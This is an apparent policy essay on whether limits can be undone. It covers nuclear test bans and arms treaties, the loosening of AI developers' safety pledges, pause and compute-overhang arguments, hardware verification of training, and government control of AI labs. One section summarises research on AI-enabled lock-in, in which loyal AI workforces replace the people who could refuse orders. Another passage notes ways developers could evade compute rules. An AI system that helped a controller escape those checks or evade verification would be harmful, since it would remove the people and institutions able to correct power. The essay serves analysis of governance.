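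In July 1961, with a crisis building over Berlin, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would resume nuclear tests in the autumn. The Soviet Union announced the decision on August 30 and tested on September 1. It carried out 59 tests before the year ended, including the largest man-made explosion ever, of about 50 megatons. The United States responded with a small underground test on September 15 but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962.

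President Kennedy concluded that the Soviets had prepared in secret while they negotiated. In March 1962 he said the United States had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year, and that October the Cuban missile crisis frightened the American and Soviet governments. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to a new limit, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Underground tests stayed legal because Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year and Moscow would accept only three. The treaty therefore restored only the part of the earlier limit that each side could check from outside, with its own aircraft and instruments. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international physicians' group that opposes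 nuclear weapons, recounts that the nuclear states then went on developing new weapons through underground tests.

### A halt that has lasted since 1992

The American military chiefs supported the 1963 treaty on condition that the country stayed ready to test in the atmosphere again. President Clinton struck a similar bargain in 1995. Congress had forced a halt to all testing in 1992, and Clinton had extended it. To win support for a permanent ban, he promised to keep the ability to resume testing. He also said he would be prepared to leave the ban if his officials could no longer vouch for a type of warhead that the country depended on.

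Ritchie, whose account of decaying weapons programmes covers this period, argues that keeping the option to resume made the halt acceptable. That fits the payoffs above, since a state that can respond quickly needs less trust. American test teams found that actual readiness had declined badly, so the promise of being able to resume seems to have mattered more than the capability. Readiness also has a drawback, because a rival cannot easily tell whether a state is preparing to respond to a breach or to commit one. Soviet scientists could test two days after the announcement in 1961 because they had prepared.

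The permanent ban on nuclear tests shows how much harder it is to bring a limit into force than to leave one. Negotiators in Geneva could not reach the unanimity they needed, so supporters took the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on September 10, 1996. But the treaty takes effect only when all 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. Nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

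Yet more countries refrain from nuclear testing than are legally bound to. France ended its own moratorium in 1995 and carried out six tests in the Pacific. After protests around the world, it stopped, signed the test ban treaty and dismantled the test site. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and since then only North Korea has done so openly.

On October 30, 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an episode of their arms-control podcast, that the Pentagon does not test warheads. The Energy Department tests them, and many of its experiments involve no nuclear explosion. Three days after the announcement, the energy secretary said that the planned tests would not involve one either. President Putin nevertheless told his officials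 to draw up proposals for preparing Russian tests.

The experts interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (2025) agreed that other countries would follow an American nuclear test with their own and use the chance to catch up. The United States has carried out about half of all nuclear explosions and has the most test data, so it has the most to lose from a new round of testing.

By October 2026 no country had openly resumed nuclear test explosions, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The Energy Department estimated in 2017 that a simple test would take six to ten months, so either Trump did not mean a nuclear explosion or officials did not hurry. The accusations behind his order have continued. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump accused Russia and China of testing and that both deny it. In 2026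 the United States alleged that China had set off a very small nuclear explosion at its old test site, Lop Nur, in June 2020. Data from the treaty's monitoring stations and other seismic networks are inconclusive. Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force, but it is not, partly because the United States has not ratified it.

A state can try to hide a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity, which muffles the shock. On September 30, 2026, NNSA, the agency in charge of American warheads, set off ordinary explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the allegations against China. The United States is also seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China, according to *US and China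 discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). If both efforts work, they would help repair the confidence that a moratorium depends on, but neither has settled the dispute about 2020.

### Three treaties that ended

The main treaties on nuclear arms between Washington and Moscow took much longer to negotiate than to leave.

| Treaty | What it limited | Time to negotiate | How it ended |
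|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | About two and a half years | United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Six years, with a break | United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | About a year | Expired in February 2026 |

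President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty, arguing that it stopped the country from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states such as North Korea. Putin called the decision a mistake but no threat to Russia. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

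Nothing has replaced the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defence. The United States put 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a Russian attack. In 2018 Putin presented new weapons, including a nuclear-powered underwater drone, as his answer to American defences. Russia might have built some of them anyway, but the drone would still exist even if the two governments signed the treaty again.

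The INF Treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied it. The Trump administration gave the violation as its reason for leaving and also complained that China, which had never joined, was building such missiles freely. Sixteen days after the treaty ended in August 2019, the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have prohibited. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did, then dropped that promise in August 2025.

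New START ended without the United States or Russia giving notice, because it had an end date and they had already used its only extension. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to stay within the limits. In September 2025 he offered to keep them for another year if the United States did the same. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reports that Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

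Those six months ended in August without a new agreement. Kommersant's source said there was no dialogue between the two countries at the time. In late September a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", because they would be long and meticulous (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. They promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). China has little reason to accept equal limits. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 (Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026)). The United States and Russia could have extended their agreement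 informally, but an agreement now needs China's consent too.

As far as outsiders can tell, the treaty's end has not yet changed the arsenals much, but each side could change them quickly. Many American missiles carry fewer warheads than they could hold, and the spare warheads are in storage. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that Washington had confirmed it was ready to load some of them and to convert aircraft back to nuclear use (Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*). He was blaming the United States for the treaty's end, so his claim about Washington's readiness is one side's account.

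A lapsed arms treaty has been replaced before. START I expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, took effect fourteen months later. The United States and Russia then both had inspectors with fifteen years of practice and governments that wanted a deal. As of 2026, US inspectors have not visited a Russian missile base for more than six years, so a replacement for New START would be harder to build even if the politics improved.

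### Company promises

AI has had no binding joint limit, but its developers made something like a voluntary one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Several have since loosened their policies, for reasons that follow the logic of the payoff table.

Anthropic made the strictest promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, which matched levels of model capability with safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training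 of more powerful models" when its safety procedures fell behind.

Anthropic had already loosened the policy in places. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had left too little time to improve the tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, eight days before releasing the first model under its main security standard, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that criminals were more likely to misuse such a model by getting round its safeguards than by stealing it.

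The change of February 24, 2026 went much further. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to do the latter if others don't. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but judged it likely enough to prepare for.

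Anthropic still promises to delay models in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay that model until it has a strong case for safety, but only while it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can show that catastrophic risks are contained, it will delay to match their safety.

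These promises are sensible answers to the payoff table, but neither requires Anthropic to wait in the most likely case, where several companies have models of similar ability and outsiders cannot confirm that all of them are safe. This was the situation in late 2026.

Other companies had written similar exits earlier. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 described some of its measures as recommendations for the industry and warned that they would protect society only if all relevant organisations adopted them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing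 development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

Critics answer that a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when it becomes hard to keep. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think no laboratory's safety promise is worth anything. He asks why anyone else should commit if Anthropic cannot.

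A company that pauses alone gets the worst outcome in the table, and Anthropic is right that such a pause may not make the world safer. But the critics point to a real harm that Anthropic leaves out of its reasoning. Rivals use a company's public promises to predict what it will do, and a broken promise lowers their confidence in the next one. Any future industry agreement would depend on that confidence.

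The promise is also easy to change. A state leaving the ABM Treaty had to wait six months, whereas Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, and it had issued three more versions by May 26. GovAI notes that such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Under California's SB 53, passed in 2025, large developers can still loosen their policies, but they must publish their frameworks and justify material changes.

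### Does a pause store up progress?

Opponents of a pause argue that it would only postpone progress and then release it all at once. AI improves through several inputs, including chips, money and better methods. If governments capped the size of training runs, factories would still make chips and researchers would still improve methods on smaller models. Once the cap was lifted, developers could use everything they had accumulated. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in a 2023 essay. He wrote that building advanced AI sooner would probably make its arrival more gradual because there would be less of a "compute overhang", or unused computing power.

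*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months. If the inputs to training kept growing at that rate during a two-year cap, the first training runs after the cap ended could be sixteen times as large as the last ones before it.

Even so, developers would have reached the same sixteenfold increase without the cap, so the pause creates no extra capability by that date. But society would face two years of development in a few months. A government could spread that out by raising the cap in steps. If it let training runs double in size every three months, while the trend continued to double every six, developers would return to the trend after two more years.

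The inputs would probably also grow more slowly during a pause. Companies buy chips because they expect to earn money from better models, so a credible two-year cap would give them less reason to buy, although people would still need chips to use existing models. Developing better methods also takes computing. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research computing on experiments and other work, not on the final training of the models it released. A strict pause would cover those experiments, but a cap on only the largest runs would allow many of them.

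The nearest historical example of work building up during a pause is Soviet nuclear testing in 1961. Scientists had kept designing bombs during the halt and tested many of them in one autumn. But those 59 tests were the only ones in three years, or about 20 a year, compared with 16 in 1957 and 34 in 1958. So it is doubtful that the Soviet programme got further than it would have without the halt.

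Nobody has paused AI development, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect. Chinese laboratories have kept developing better methods despite a shortage of chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China, and in early 2025 its reasoning model R1 competed with the best American ones. If a control on hardware ended, methods like these would also work on the new chips. The Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong are stored computing power that one decision in Beijing could release.

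A halt on releasing models would let even more progress build up, because developers could keep training in private. The order that suspended Fable 5 did not require Anthropic to stop research. If the suspension had lasted a year, customers would probably have received several generations of improvement at once when it ended.

These cases support a modest version of the claim, that a pause on one input, such as large training runs, will probably lead to a jump in AI capabilities when it ends if the other inputs keep advancing. A pause that also covered chips, experiments and internal models would lead to a much smaller jump, but more people would have to accept it and many more things would have to be checked.

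### Why a race may be harder to leave

People who favour a pause reply that the race itself is harder to undo, because every year of competition produces more chips, more people who know how to train advanced models, and more developers whose consent a later agreement would need. A country can restart if it pauses too early, but after ten years of racing it may be impossible to get the others to negotiate.

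The recent evidence for this is stronger. Chinese chip suppliers grew rapidly while the export controls lasted, and each new supplier weakens the control that the United States and a few allies have over advanced hardware. Published Chinese models also let companies without a frontier laboratory build advanced products, and those companies would resist a limit. Companies have also retreated from their promises. Anthropic had supported pausing in principle but concluded that it could not pause alone.

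Some facts suggest that a joint pause or limit could be rebuilt. TSMC still makes the best AI chips, and Chinese companies still pay heavily to get them. Training the most advanced models remains so expensive that an agreement could start with a fairly small number of companies. Races have also sometimes led to agreements. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, after the busiest year of nuclear testing in history, partly because they had seen in the Cuban missile crisis how dangerous the arms race could be.

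Waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis would be a bad plan, since the event might do damage that no agreement could repair. The growing number of chips and developers is probably a harder problem than a sudden jump after a pause, because a government can soften the jump by lifting the pause in steps but has no similar way to reduce the number of parties that must agree. However, a pause between a few states would not stop that growth either, which weakens this argument. If American and Chinese companies stopped training larger models, smaller developers elsewhere could keep working and might catch up.

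### What verification would need

In the payoff table, a state that can detect a breach and respond within a year needs much less trust than one that takes three years. Laws on AI training have so far relied mostly on companies to report their own computing use, as Ansari found for the European AI Act and for the American executive order before its repeal. Rivals in an arms race would want more than self-reporting.

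Ansari assessed twenty ways of using hardware to check compliance with an AI rule, some of which would work now. Cloud companies already record who uses which chips and for how long. Satellites can find large data centres by their heat, and electricity meters show how heavily a site is being used. These signals cannot reliably distinguish AI training from weather simulation. Researchers have built software that identified AI training correctly 95% of the time across ten kinds of model, but the tests didn't include attempts to hide training, so a state that disguises its work might defeat it.

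A treaty would benefit most from a chip that counts its own calculations and can prove the count to an inspector. One design puts about 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up at most about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100. The chip would stop working once it used up its licensed allowance. The H100 already has counters that engineers use to find faults, but anyone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them, and they were not designed to resist a government. No working prototype of the secure version exists.

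Ansari cites estimates of eighteen months to four years to develop the new chips and another four years for them to become common enough. The total, five and a half to eight years, is about as long as he expects chipmaking to stay as concentrated as it is now. A treaty signed today would therefore have to work without these chips for years. He argues that inspectors would only need chips that show when someone has tampered with them, not chips that are impossible to tamper with. International nuclear inspectors work on the same principle, with seals and cameras that they check on later visits.

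The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground explosions because the negotiators could not agree how to check them. A first AI agreement could likewise cover only training runs that need a very large data centre, which other states have a fair chance of finding. Developers could respond by spreading the work across several smaller sites or using more efficient methods, and Ansari lists both among the main threats to rules based on computing power. States could then still compete in smaller runs, much as they went on testing bombs underground for another three decades.

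## Can a government that takes control of AI companies hand it back?

A government can begin taking control of the AI companies on its own territory with one order, without a rival's agreement. How hard that control is to give up depends on how far the government has gone. If it has only asked for reports, it can end the arrangement with another order. Giving back a company that it has run for years is much harder.

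| Degree | What the government does | American example | What giving it up involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Makes companies tell it about their models | Biden's order of 2023, which lasted until January 2025 | Ending the duty, though officials keep what they learned |
| Pre-release review | Tests models before the public gets them | The executive order of June 2026 | Closing the testing programme |
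| Procurement pressure | Sets conditions for buying, or refuses to buy | The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic in 2026 | Lifting the ban and rebuilding the business |
| Equity stakes | Owns shares, with or without votes | 10% of the chipmaker Intel, from 2025 | Finding buyers for the shares |
| Direction of operations | Gives the managers orders | The railways, 1917 to 1920 | Returning the plant and settling who pays for losses |
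| Ownership | Owns the plant and whatever it produces | Atomic energy from 1946 | Finding a private industry able to take over |

The ranking is rough, because a government with a silent 5% stake has less say over a company than one that can delay its products for a month.

### Review and shares

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. Under the order, officials use classified tests to decide which models have advanced hacking abilities. The developers of those models may then give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing them to trusted partners. A clause says this may not be read as permitting compulsory licensing, according to the law firm Taft's note *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on May 21. He postponed it, reportedly after calls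 from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

The review is voluntary, but some lawyers expect it to lead to more oversight. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points to the systems that support the review, including benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the order as a possible foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Trump issued it less than seventeen months after he revoked Biden's compulsory reporting rule. His order is legally weaker than that rule, but it offers officials access to the models themselves, which Biden's rule did not.

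Government equity stakes in the AI laboratories are still only proposals. On the day of Trump's order, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and give ordinary Americans votes, board representation and dividends (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Sam Altman told Sanders that he too wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but could not support 50% (Cappelletti and Kim 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*). That Friday, Trump said the government might take stakes as well. According to a Financial Times report relayed in July by Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*), Altman was proposing 5%. By early December, Congress had not passed Sanders's bill, and no leading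 laboratory had announced a deal.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the Trump administration already holds stakes of some kind in about 20 private companies.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon has used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 it asked Anthropic to accept a new contract term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

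Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Pentagon confirmed in letters dated March 3 that it had designated the company a supply chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes this as the first such designation of an American company. The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

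In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures within about a month and ruled against the government on August 27. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes them as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. In Washington, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, citing an active military conflict. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*), and the court upheld it 2–1 on September 25. The majority held that the law covers what a supplier does, whatever its motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant the law to cover only deliberate subversion.

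Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on October 13, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

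Judge Lin's first order restored much of the earlier situation. When the government argued in August that Anthropic still had its federal contracts and had risen in value, she answered that this was the result of her injunction. But lifting the label does not guarantee that the Pentagon will return as a customer. Her ruling leaves it free to buy from someone else, and since January Hegseth has required the "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. He had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised the company's concerns.

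The appeals ruling may remain a precedent after the dispute ends. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns that the Pentagon can now treat openly agreed licence terms as a security risk. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He argues that a company may decline the military's business, but that the military cannot depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. Both positions are reasonable. The precedent worries other suppliers because the Pentagon could have got what Thayer wants by cancelling the contract, which Anthropic had offered to help it do.

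### What earlier seizures left behind

President Wilson took control of the American railways on December 28, 1917, when wartime freight had jammed the lines to the Atlantic ports. The owners kept their shares, and Congress guaranteed them a yearly payment based on their average earnings before the seizure. The government pooled equipment and terminals and raised wages. It also raised rates, but by less than its costs grew, and lost more than $1 billion in 26 months.

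William McAdoo, who ran the railways for the US government, asked Congress in December 1918 for five more years of government control. The railway unions wanted the government to buy the companies outright. The Republicans who had won Congress that November refused both, and the companies got their lines back on March 1, 1920. Returning them was fairly easy because the owners, the track and most of the managers were still there.

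The legal conditions of 1917 did not return, though. The Transportation Act of 1920 gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, which already controlled maximum rates, power over minimum rates, mergers, share issues and the closing of lines. A railway that earned more than 6% had to give up half of the excess. Congress dropped that rule in 1933, but it did not deregulate most freight rates until 1980 or abolish the Commission until the end of 1995. Railway regulation had been growing since 1887, so Congress might have passed some of the 1920 measures without the war.

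Atomic energy had no private industry to return to. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the only owner of nuclear fuel and of the plants that produced it. Congress opened reactors to private owners in 1954, under licence, but kept the fuel publicly owned for another ten years. Power companies also feared the cost of an accident, so in 1957 Congress capped their liability and promised up to $500 million of public money on top of their insurance. A later version of that law is still in force, and the government has never given up ownership of the nuclear weapons plants.

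The US government ran uranium enrichment until July 1998, when it sold the business to investors in a single share sale for about $1.9 billion. The new company had two old plants that used a lot of electricity. It closed one in 2001 and the other in 2013, and filed for bankruptcy in 2014. The government still owned the contaminated sites and had to clean them up. In 2024 Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, with waivers for a few years, and released $2.7 billion to rebuild the domestic industry.

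General Motors went back to private owners more completely. The government put about $50 billion into the carmaker, pushed out its chief executive in March 2009, and held 61% of the shares when the company left bankruptcy that July. The government began selling in November 2010 and sold its last shares in December 2013, at a loss of more than $10 billion. The Obama administration had never wanted to run a car company. Other carmakers had kept competing throughout, and investors were ready to buy GM's shares.

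The same financial crisis led to a takeover that has not ended. In September 2008 the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee home mortgages, and described this as temporary. Judge Lin's August 2026 order still referred to the director of a federal housing agency as their conservator. From 2012 the Treasury took nearly all of their profits, which gave it a reason to keep them that it never had with General Motors.

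A later government might gladly sell a stake in AI companies that were losing money. Lichtenberg, pointing to the billions that OpenAI and xAI were losing, called a government stake "a bailout in a blazer". If the companies became very profitable, the Treasury would come to depend on the dividends, and selling would be harder. Sanders's fund would also pay citizens directly, and they could vote against a government that tried to end the payments. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and the governor met fierce opposition when he cut it in 2016. Supporters might not mind if a stake were hard to give up, since they want the public to share in AI's gains permanently. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits.

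### Does emergency power ever shrink back?

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave a general explanation for these leftovers in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which compares the growth of government to a ratchet. He argued that governments grow fast in a crisis and shrink afterwards, but not to where they would have been without it, because officials and interest groups have learned to use the new powers, courts have approved them and the public has got used to them.

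Spending figures give Higgs only weak support. American federal spending was about 10% of national output in 1940, more than 40% in 1944 and under 12% in 1948. But Higgs was more concerned with authority than with money, and the Defense Production Act supports him better on that point. Congress passed it in 1950 for the Korean War. Four of its seven parts, including wage and price controls and the power to requisition property, lapsed in 1953, but Congress has renewed the rest many times. Biden relied on the act in 2023 to require reports from AI developers, and Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in 2026.

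There are also counterexamples. In April 1952 President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled on June 2 that he had no power to do so, and the owners got the mills back the same day. The decision left presidents with less power than they had claimed, and Judge Lin cited it to explain why she could stop agencies from carrying out a presidential order. The federal government also left the railways in private hands for nearly all of the Second World War.

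A change of ownership seems to be one of the easier things to reverse. The British government nationalised most of the steel industry in 1951. A Conservative government then sold nearly all of it, a Labour one nationalised it again in 1967, and Margaret Thatcher's government sold it in 1988. In April 2025 Parliament took one day to give ministers power over the Chinese-owned steelworks at Scunthorpe.

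Higgs's claim is more useful if it means that governments usually give back the assets and keep some of the rules, because the claim that some trace of control always remains is almost impossible to refute. The stronger version describes the railways and the Defense Production Act. It fits uranium enrichment less well, because investors took over the business and could not keep it going.

### Why AI might be different

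A railway company that got its lines back in 1920 could start running trains the next day, but an AI company might have no business left to restart. If the government merged the leading laboratories into one project, it would pool their chips and mix their research teams, and their customers would find other suppliers or do without. After five years, the original companies might exist only as groups of shareholders with a claim for compensation.

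In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson worry that such a merger would concentrate power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most mental work. If the project had no Western rivals, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a motive to expose it. The project could also keep its best systems for itself, because it would not need to sell them to keep up with competitors. It would work more closely with the government than several companies could, since there is only one president to deal with.

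A careful government could write safeguards into the project, such as licensing other companies to adapt the models and sell access to them, or barring the project from political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson reply that such limits would rest on policy rather than the need to survive competition, "so they would be easier to go back on." Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports their argument. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth's terms because it had other customers, and Hegseth could dismiss its objections because he had other suppliers. In a single project neither side could go elsewhere, and a researcher who objected would be working for the government.

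Unlike a railway, a model's weights can be copied, so a government could return them and still keep a copy. It could give the project's best model to every former owner at almost no cost, but it could also go on using the model itself, even if it had promised to stop. Anthropic is already in a similar position with the Pentagon's version of Claude. Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses it and has no technical means of enforcing its restrictions, so only the contract and the law limit that use.

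Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought acknowledge the uncertainty, but their best guess is that centralising would do net harm. They think the gap between a well-run and a badly run project matters more than the choice between one project and several. They also doubt that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs should reduce the number of developers, but if revenue from AGI were more than twice the cost of building it, two projects could still cover their costs. Governments can also get much of what they want from private companies through defence contracts, as they do with aircraft.

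### AI that helps its controller stay

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a more radical argument in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). Regimes have ended because rulers died, their successors wanted something else, soldiers and officials stopped obeying, or foreigners defeated them, and advanced AI could weaken most of these causes. A digital system can store goals exactly and correct any errors, so a regime's aims need not drift between generations. An AI workforce does not age, and its owner could test its loyalty repeatedly. If it did the jobs of soldiers and officials, there would be no people in those jobs to refuse orders.

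The conclusion depends on strong conditions. The AI would have to do nearly everything that people do and reliably follow its controller's goals, and there would have to be no outside power strong enough to interfere. Under these conditions, the three authors think an institution could keep its aims for millions of years. They argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely or that any present government is close to it.

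AI could make a government much less likely to hand back control even if it only weakened the checks that might force it to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 20% chance that a court, an election or a wave of resignations forces the government to give up control. The government then has about an 11% chance of keeping control for ten years. If AI reduces the yearly chance to 2%, the chance of keeping control for ten years rises to about 82%.

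People who are less worried that a government would keep control of AI companies point to checks that would survive a takeover, such as the ability of skilled staff to leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to go to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. But those employees had another company to go to, and a single government project would leave Western researchers without a comparable employer at home. Threats to leave also become less effective as models do more of the work at the leading companies.

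A government project that drove away its talent would also soon lose its advantage, provided that others were still developing AI, because the best open models have recently been only a few months behind the best closed ones. Merging the Western laboratories would not stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. If the project's AI sped up its research enough, however, its lead could grow, which would be more dangerous. Forethought considers this a serious risk, though one that outside oversight and compulsory sharing of slightly older models could make very small.

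Courts and elections would remain as well, and both have helped end government control before. The 1918 election helped to end federal control of the railways, and the Supreme Court took less than two months to return the steel mills. The Anthropic case is less encouraging. Two courts disagreed about the same conduct, and the one that sided with the Pentagon stressed how much deference judges owe the government on national security. The government would invoke national security in almost every dispute over a merged AI project. Judges might still protect a company's right to its property, but they would probably be slower to question how officials use the technology.

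### Who thinks it can be undone

Supporters of public control tend to see it as the more reversible choice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would end up running the most advanced AI work. He would rather trust a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries than the head of a start-up. Voters can remove a president after four years but not a company's chief executive.

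Opponents of nationalisation doubt that voters would still be in charge. Sacks wrote in June 2026 that it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave America with a Chinese-style social credit system, in which the state rewards and punishes citizens for their behaviour. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, said he had been warning other technology chiefs for six months that the government was going to nationalise their companies. Both men have money or allies in the industry, but their worry can be judged separately from those interests. Forethought reached a similar one starting from concerns about AI safety.

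The two camps often mean different degrees of control. Aschenbrenner's confidence in elections is most convincing for review schemes and minority stakes, which leave the companies intact. The opponents' fear is most convincing for a single project, where the people deciding whether to give up control would also have the best AI. Neither Trump's order nor a 5% stake brings the United States close to a single project.

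### Is private control hard to reverse too?

A government that leaves AI in private hands may find it harder to take control later. The most obvious reason is price, since the American constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property. By Lichtenberg's figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew 47-fold between early 2025 and May 2026, to nearly $47 billion. If investors had valued the company at twenty times its revenue throughout (an invented multiple), buying it would have cost about $20 billion at the start of that period and $940 billion at the end. By comparison, the General Motors rescue cost about $50 billion. Sanders's tax would avoid this cost by collecting shares, but the owners would certainly challenge it in court.

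AI companies also gain allies as they grow. Several planned to sell shares to the public in 2026, which would give pension funds and small savers a reason to oppose a takeover. The postponement of the May order suggests that the industry already has influence. The government also needs the companies' products. Shortly after labelling Anthropic a risk, the Pentagon told it that "we are very close here" on a contract, and by August officials were discussing its Mythos model for sensitive work.

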